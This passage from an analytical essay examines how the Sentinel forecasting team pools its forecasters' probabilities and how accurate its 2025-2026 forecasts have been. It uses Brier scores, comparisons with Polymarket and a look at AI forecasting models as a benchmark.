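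The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after combining their forecasts. For example, if two forecasters at 10% and 50% agree that some news doubles the odds, their combined forecast rises from 25% to 40% in either order. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, updating first gives 42%, while averaging first gives 46%.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. Averaging log odds (the logarithms of the odds) is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives each event a third. Rescaling the geometric mean's answers to add up to 100%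 would make the probability of the first event depend on whether anyone asked about the other two.

The post also argues that the arithmetic mean limits the harm from one unreliable source, as the London forecast illustrates. A commenter pointed out that it doesn't when that source overestimates the chance of a rare event. If nine people say a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and one says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

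*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right method depends on how the estimates arose. If one source is right and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is correct. If the sources repeat the same evidence, the geometric mean of odds is correct. If they have independent evidence and all started from 50%, the correct method is to multiply their odds without taking a root. For estimates of 30% and 80%, the three methods give 55%, 57% and 63%.

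### Extremizing

Multiplying the odds without taking a root is a strong form of extremizing, which moves an aggregate further from 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives two reasons to extremize. The first is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near the ends of the scale tend to push an arithmetic mean towards the middle. The median avoids this problem, and arguably so does the average of log odds. The second reason is that each forecaster stays cautious because they know only part of the evidence, while the group knows more.

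The starting point doesn't have to be 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, study a method that moves the average away from what people would have believed before seeing any specific evidence. Applied to log odds, it is

$$\ell_{\text{final}} = b + d\,(\bar{\ell} - b),$$

where ℓ̄ is the forecasters' average log odds, b is the log odds of the starting point and d is the strength of the adjustment. Setting d = 1 gives the ordinary geometric mean of odds. For large groups, the value of d that gives the best worst-case guarantee is about 1.73, provided that each extra expert adds less new information than the last. The theorem is about estimating a quantity, so using it for log odds is an extension.

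For rare events, the starting point can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the forecast. With d at 1.73, Samotsvety's 9.7% for an AI catastrophe falls to 2% if the starting point is 50% but rises to 15% if it is 5%. Nobody knows the proper starting point for an event that has never happened, so extremizing such a forecast could easily make it worse.

### Tests on real forecasts

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, compared several methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median, and an extremized version of it did best. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging by correcting individual forecasts for miscalibration and then averaging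 the log odds, though much of the improvement may have come from the correction.

On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the geometric mean of odds also did better than the median and the arithmetic mean. With more weight on recent forecasts, its Brier score was 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Extremizing lowered its score to 0.111, or to 0.106 with the site's historical rate of "Yes" answers as the starting point, though both adjustments relied on knowing how the questions had turned out. Without the extra weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of mean.

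More recent tests show smaller or less consistent differences between methods. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), the median of thirty human forecasts generally beat the mean. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports nearly identical scores for the mean (0.1140), trimmed mean (0.1142) and median (0.1138) of ten AI forecasts, all better than a single forecast (0.1182). Averaging log odds didn't consistently beat averaging probabilities in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which also used AI forecasts.

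These tests are a limited guide to Sentinel's forecasts. The tests with human forecasters mostly involved much larger groups, and Brier scores are barely affected by errors in the probabilities of very unlikely events, where the methods' results differ most.

### What suits four people who talk to each other?

Sentinel's forecasters read much of the same news and discuss it, so their evidence overlaps heavily. By the reasoning of Tammet and colleagues, this overlap favours the geometric mean of odds and leaves little reason to extremize. Trimming would suit such a small group poorly, because with four people it discards half the estimates and leaves a result very close to the median.

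For everyday questions, the choice of method usually changes the answer by only a few percentage points. It matters more when one person strongly disagrees. In the podcast discussion of Iran, the forecasters' final probabilities for the regime falling by the end of August 2025 were 5%, 11% and 45%. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 15%, the arithmetic mean 20% and the median 11%.

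The geometric mean of odds can almost cancel out one forecaster's high estimate, which is its biggest drawback for an organisation that tries to give early warnings. If three forecasters give a catastrophe 0.1% and the fourth gives it 20%, the aggregate is 0.4%, while the arithmetic mean is 5%. The fourth forecaster may be wrong, but may also have noticed something the others missed. For unlikely catastrophes, Sentinel would do better to publish every estimate with a sentence on why the outlier disagrees.

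Readers can at least see from the range that somebody said 20%. But it isn't a confidence interval, because it has no stated chance of containing the right answer. A single person sets each end, and the range tends to widen as more people answer. If Sentinel drew four forecasters independently from a large pool, the range would contain the pool's median opinion 87.5% of the time, missing it only when all four fell on the same side. Even then, the range could miss the right answer, because the whole pool could be wrong.

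The "range" column in Samotsvety's 2024 summary is easy to misread because it reports two different measures. It gives the lowest and highest estimates for catastrophes that forecasters judged individually, and a 90% interval for catastrophes, such as solar storms, where Samotsvety relied on a model.

### Estimates in dollars

Some of Sentinel's forecasts are amounts rather than probabilities. In April 2026, it estimated the damage that a cyberattack or cyber campaign might cause within a year. It gave an "aggregate 95th percentile" of $78 billion, a range from $10 billion to $300 billion, and a "median" of $100 billion.

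A 95th percentile is the amount that the damage has a 5% chance of exceeding. Each forecaster presumably gave one such amount, the lowest being $10 billion and the highest $300 billion. The $78 billion figure is most plausibly the geometric mean of all the forecasters' amounts, taken directly rather than through odds because the estimates are sums of money.

The $100 billion "median" is almost certainly the middle one of the forecasters' 95th percentiles. It can't be the median damage, which would have to be below the 95th percentile. The same issue also gives only a 14% chance of damage above $15 billion, so the forecasters must have thought the damage would probably be less than that.

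If so, the figures also limit how many people could have answered. Three estimates with the same lowest, highest and median values would have a geometric mean of $67 billion, and four would have at most $74 billion. Five can reach $78 billion, for example with $10, $80, $100, $120 and $300 billion. So either at least five people contributed, one more than the newsletter's by-line usually lists, or Sentinel combined the amounts in some other way.

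## How accurate have Sentinel's published forecasts been?

In March 2026, two readers asked Sentinel for calibration figures. Sentinel replied "Yep", linked to a note on Sempere's Substack page and said it could mention it in the next newsletter, but the 9 March issue doesn't. The note's contents couldn't be checked, and Sentinel doesn't seem to have published a scorecard anywhere else. For now, the only way to judge its accuracy is to score its forecasts one by one.

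Sentinel's issues in early 2026 typically contained five to ten yes-or-no forecasts, or a few hundred a year at that rate. That should be enough for a scorecard that reveals large errors, such as events given a 30% chance happening half the time, but not small ones. If 100 unrelated events each have a 30% chance, the number that happen will typically differ from 30 by about five through luck alone.

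### Eleven forecasts from spring 2026

The table covers all eleven yes-or-no forecasts due by the end of November from the 9 March and 20 April 2026 issues, to avoid picking only flattering examples. It shows the Brier score each forecast gets if the event happened and if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if yes | Score if no | Outcome |
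|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 US troops in Iran before May | 21% | 0.62 | 0.04 | not scored |
| More than 100 US and Israeli deaths before July | 38% | 0.38 | 0.14 | not scored |
| Hormuz traffic at 75% of pre-war levels before April | 39% | 0.37 | 0.15 | no |
| The same, before May | 61% | 0.15 | 0.37 | no |
| No war-related airspace closures outside Iran in April | 39% | 0.37 | 0.15 | not scored |
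| Major Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in April | 33% | 0.45 | 0.11 | not scored |
| China invades any Taiwanese territory before July | 0.8% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | no |
| China launches a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before July | 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.00003 | no |
| US-Iran hostilities continuing on 3 November | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | not scored |
| Democrats take the US Senate | 41% | 0.35 | 0.17 | not scored |
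| More than a month of free shipping through Hormuz by 3 November | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | not scored |

The score leaves out seven forecasts, including the one on the Senate election, because Sentinel's issues up to 20 April don't show how they turned out.

The outcomes of the two Hormuz forecasts are clearer. On 20 April, Sentinel reported that the strait was still largely closed after a brief rise in traffic, and that Iran refused to reopen it until the US ended its blockade. The answer for April was therefore "no". The answer for May was almost certainly also "no", since only ten days remained for traffic to recover. The two forecasts have an average score of 0.262, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% to both.

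Adding the two Taiwan forecasts halves the average to 0.131, but almost anyone would have given a Chinese invasion within four months a very low chance. Easy questions like these can make an average look impressive, so comparing it with 0.25 doesn't reveal much.

A fairer standard is the score that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect with the same probabilities. For an event with probability p, this is

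$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Someone who correctly gives an event a 39% chance therefore expects to score 0.24, barely better than someone who always says 50%, because the event is that uncertain. If all eleven forecasts gave the correct probabilities, their expected average score would be 0.18. The actual average is between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on how the other seven turned out.

Even the complete score would be weak evidence of the team's accuracy. If the eleven questions were unrelated, luck would typically move a calibrated team's average score by about 0.04 in either direction. But seven of them depend on the war with Iran and three on China's intentions towards Taiwan, so they are closer to three separate tests than eleven. The two Hormuz questions overlap even more, because any recovery before April would also have counted as a recovery before May. A single mistake or lucky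 guess about how long Iran could keep the strait closed would shift the scores of several forecasts at once.

### Forecasts that later issues settled

Sentinel's newsletters also show how some of its earlier forecasts turned out. The next table lists one forecast for each of eleven events, taken from the newsletter and the episode summaries of its audio version, *Sentinel Minutes*.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Score |
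|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December | 52% | no | 0.27 |
| 10 November | Supreme Court rules against most of Trump's tariffs | 71% | yes | 0.08 |
| 24 November | Russian and Ukrainian officials negotiate face to face before February | 25% | yes | 0.56 |
| 24 November | Nicolás Maduro still in power in Venezuela at the end of March | 51% | no | 0.26 |
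| 15 December | US seizes another Venezuela-related oil tanker by the end of January | 38% | yes | 0.38 |
| 15 December | US strike on Venezuelan land within three months | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| 15 December | EU uses frozen Russian assets for Ukraine's defence by the end of January | 23% | no | 0.05 |
| 12 January 2026 | US strike on Iranian territory by 31 March | 59% | yes | 0.17 |
| 12 January | Ali Khamenei out of power in Iran by 31 March | 26.5% | yes | 0.54 |
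| 19 January | Iranian regime falls before March | 8.6% | no | 0.01 |
| About 6 April | Viktor Orbán loses Hungary's election | 56% | yes | 0.19 |

The average score is 0.24, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be expected to average 0.21. The three worst scores all come from events that happened even though the forecasters thought they probably wouldn't.

This sample is probably biased against Sentinel, because newsletters report events more often than non-events. In November, for instance, during a severe water shortage in Tehran, the forecasters gave a 13% chance that at least 500,000 people would be evacuated from the city by the end of January. If that didn't happen, later issues had little reason to mention it, and a good forecast would be missing from the sample. The table also covers only forecasts whose outcomes were already known, so it can't replace a scorecard that uses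 a fixed rule to choose forecasts. But it shows no sign of serious overconfidence. Every event that the forecasters gave more than a 55% chance happened, and they rarely went above 75% or below 10% on these questions.

Scoring Sentinel's forecasts properly would require deciding how to resolve some ambiguous cases. On 24 November, Sentinel gave a 71% chance that the US military would attack Venezuelan territory before 2026. On 29 December, it reported that the US had "likely covertly struck a facility in Venezuela", and a week later that the US had openly attacked the country and captured Maduro. If the covert strike counts as a military attack, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.08. If it doesn't, the score is 0.50, because the open attack came just after the deadline.

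Sometimes it isn't clear which number to score. The summary of the 23 February issue gives a 12% chance that an oil tanker would get through to Cuba by the end of April, while the main text gives 6.5%. The 6.5% figure and its range match those of an unrelated forecast about Iranian cyberattacks, so somebody probably copied the wrong line. Sentinel corrects some of its mistakes. In April, it told readers that its forecasters' median date for "superintelligence" was 2031, not 2039, as it had printed a week earlier.

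### Comparisons with betting markets

Polymarket is a site where people bet on world events, and the price of a bet can be read as a probability. Comparing Sentinel with Polymarket on the same question also ensures that neither is judged on easier questions.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei, Sentinel pointed to two such comparisons. A week earlier, it had put the chance of a US strike before April at 66% and reported Polymarket's figure as 20.5%. In early February, it had given Khamenei a 31% chance of losing his position before April, against 19.5% on Polymarket.

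The first comparison seems to be wrong, because the 20.5% was most likely the price for a strike within days, while Sentinel's 66% covered more than a month. A snapshot of Polymarket's prices in *SITUATION REPORT February 22, 2026 22:00 UTC* (2026), an anonymous web page, gives a 20% chance of a strike by 28 February, 46% by 15 March and 57% by 31 March. bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) reports a price of 13% for a strike by 27 February, which fits the same pattern. The forecasters and the traders therefore mostly agreed. For the same deadline, Sentinel's forecast was about nine percentage points higher than the market's, not 45, and its other forecast that week, a 38% chance of a strike by 8 March, falls between the market's prices for 28 February and 15 March.

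| Question | Sentinel | Polymarket | What happened | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire in Ukraine (March 2025) | 48% | 61% | only short truces by April 2026 | 0.23 against 0.37 |
| Khamenei out by 31 March (mid-January 2026) | 26.5% | 46% | yes | 0.54 against 0.29 |
| The same (early February) | 31% | 19.5% | yes | 0.48 against 0.65 |
| US strike on Iran by 31 March (late February) | 66% | 57% | yes | 0.12 against 0.18 |

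The mid-January market price comes from *Iran's Supreme Leader* (Miller, 2026), published a day after Sentinel's forecast. In March, Sentinel listed the two comparisons that favoured it but not this one. Sentinel's early-February figure for the market might also refer to a different deadline, as the 20.5% seems to.

Sentinel was closer in three of the four comparisons, but three of the comparisons concern the same crisis and two concern the same man, so they don't show that Sentinel beats the market. Keeping up with it is still respectable. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026) reports that bets on geopolitics rose from $163.9 million to $425.4 million in the week of the attack, and that analysts flagged suspicious activity. If some traders had inside information, the market's late prices reflected knowledge that Sentinel's forecasters,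 who rely on the news, could not have had.

The January forecast of a US strike is harder to compare with the market. Sentinel gave 59% on 12 January. A week earlier, the Polymarket price for the same deadline was 28%, according to Verma (2026) in *Trump's Venezuela Strike Raises Odds Of A Broader War With Iran*. In between, Iran had cut off the internet, hundreds of protesters had died and Donald Trump was seriously considering intervention, so the market price had probably changed by 12 January too.

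Sentinel's own estimate fell to 34% on 19 January, after Iran halted the planned executions of protesters, then rose to 66% in its *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026), published on 26 January. These swings are not necessarily a fault, because the news was changing, but they mean that a single week's forecast can give a misleading impression of the team's accuracy. The 12 January estimate scores 0.17 and the 19 January estimate 0.44, although the same people made both.

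Sentinel also acknowledged in its 12 January issue that some readers, "including some sharp prediction market traders", found its Iran probabilities too high. It put the chance of a strike at 59%, of Khamenei losing power at 26.5%, and of the regime falling in 2026 at 43% (42% as first printed a week earlier). The first two events happened within seven weeks, so higher forecasts would have scored better on those questions.

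The critics may still be right about the regime. Iran replaced Khamenei with his son Mojtaba within days, and by 20 April Sentinel described the chance of the regime being toppled as "small". If the regime survives until the question closes at the end of the year, the 43% forecast will score 0.18.

One forecaster seems to have had a large influence on these estimates. On 19 January, the aggregate probability of the regime falling in 2026 was 34%, but Sentinel explained that most forecasters were at about 20% and that one person's much higher estimate had raised the aggregate. Estimates ranged up to 70%. If the regime survives the year, the aggregate will score 0.12, worse than the 0.04 for the majority's 20%.

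### Does short-range skill carry over to catastrophes?

Most of the forecasts that can be scored are about events with about a 20% to 70% chance of happening within a few months, but Sentinel cares most about events that are much less likely and much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* offers some evidence on whether people who are good at forecasting the first kind of event can be trusted on the second.

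The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about the long-term risks facing humanity. They also asked shorter-term questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate.

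This is mildly bad news for a group that presents itself mainly as a team of top forecasters. On these subjects, a strong forecasting record helped about as much as specialist knowledge, but apparently not more. However, 38 questions may have been too few to detect a modest difference, especially since several events in one field can share a cause.

If forecasters and experts do equally well on questions that resolve within three years, their scores also give no reason to prefer one group's estimates of catastrophic risk to the other's. In 2024, Samotsvety's forecasters put the chance of AI killing more than a million people within ten years at about 10%. More recently, a group of experts put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The definitions may differ,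 but the gap is large, especially since the experts' 2050 figure covers a much longer period.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is also too slow a way to test forecasts of its risk. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Each year without the catastrophe favours the lower estimate, but only by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. It would take about 250 such years in a row for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

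Some of the skill may still carry over to large catastrophes, because these often develop through smaller steps, such as a military build-up, a first strike and retaliation against neighbouring countries. Forecasters who judge these steps well can give useful warning even if their estimate of the final disaster is poor. For example, five days before the attack on Iran, Sentinel published a 66% probability of a strike, which could have helped anyone planning a trip to the Gulf.

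Sentinel could also test its low probabilities as a group, which would take years instead of centuries. If it made 200 unrelated forecasts of 1%, about two of the events should happen. If six did, that would be strong evidence that its forecasters underestimate unlikely events. The test could include the two Taiwan forecasts, which would count for more than they do in a Brier score. But it would only check forecasts of ordinary unlikely events, and forecasters might be worse at judging unprecedented ones.

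### AI forecasters as a benchmark

Sentinel's forecasters now have competition from AI models. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts of catastrophic events by several leading language models. AIRO is fully automated and tracks changes in risk almost in real time, while Sentinel's panel publishes once a week.

The Forecasting Research Institute writes that the best models "now approach superforecaster levels" of accuracy, and links to its own post arguing that they have probably reached parity. Accuracy on clearly worded questions is therefore no longer a rare skill. If a model can match the panel's probability for Hormuz traffic at any hour, the panel's weekly estimate adds less than it would have in 2024, when Sentinel started.

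Nobody has been able to score either the models or the human forecasters on catastrophes that haven't happened, so AIRO's low probabilities are no better tested than Sentinel's. Models that learned from similar data may also make similar mistakes, in which case combining several of them would help less than it seems to.

A human panel could still be better at the work that comes before a forecast, such as noticing that a story matters and turning a vague worry into a question. It can also explain why one member disagrees. These abilities are valuable for early warning, but tournament scores and Brier scores don't measure them.

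Sentinel could easily measure how much its panel improves the accuracy of its probabilities. Each week, it could give the questions to a few leading AI models before the forecasters answer, publish the models' aggregate beside its own, and score both as the questions resolve. With a few hundred questions a year, a large difference in either direction would soon be visible.
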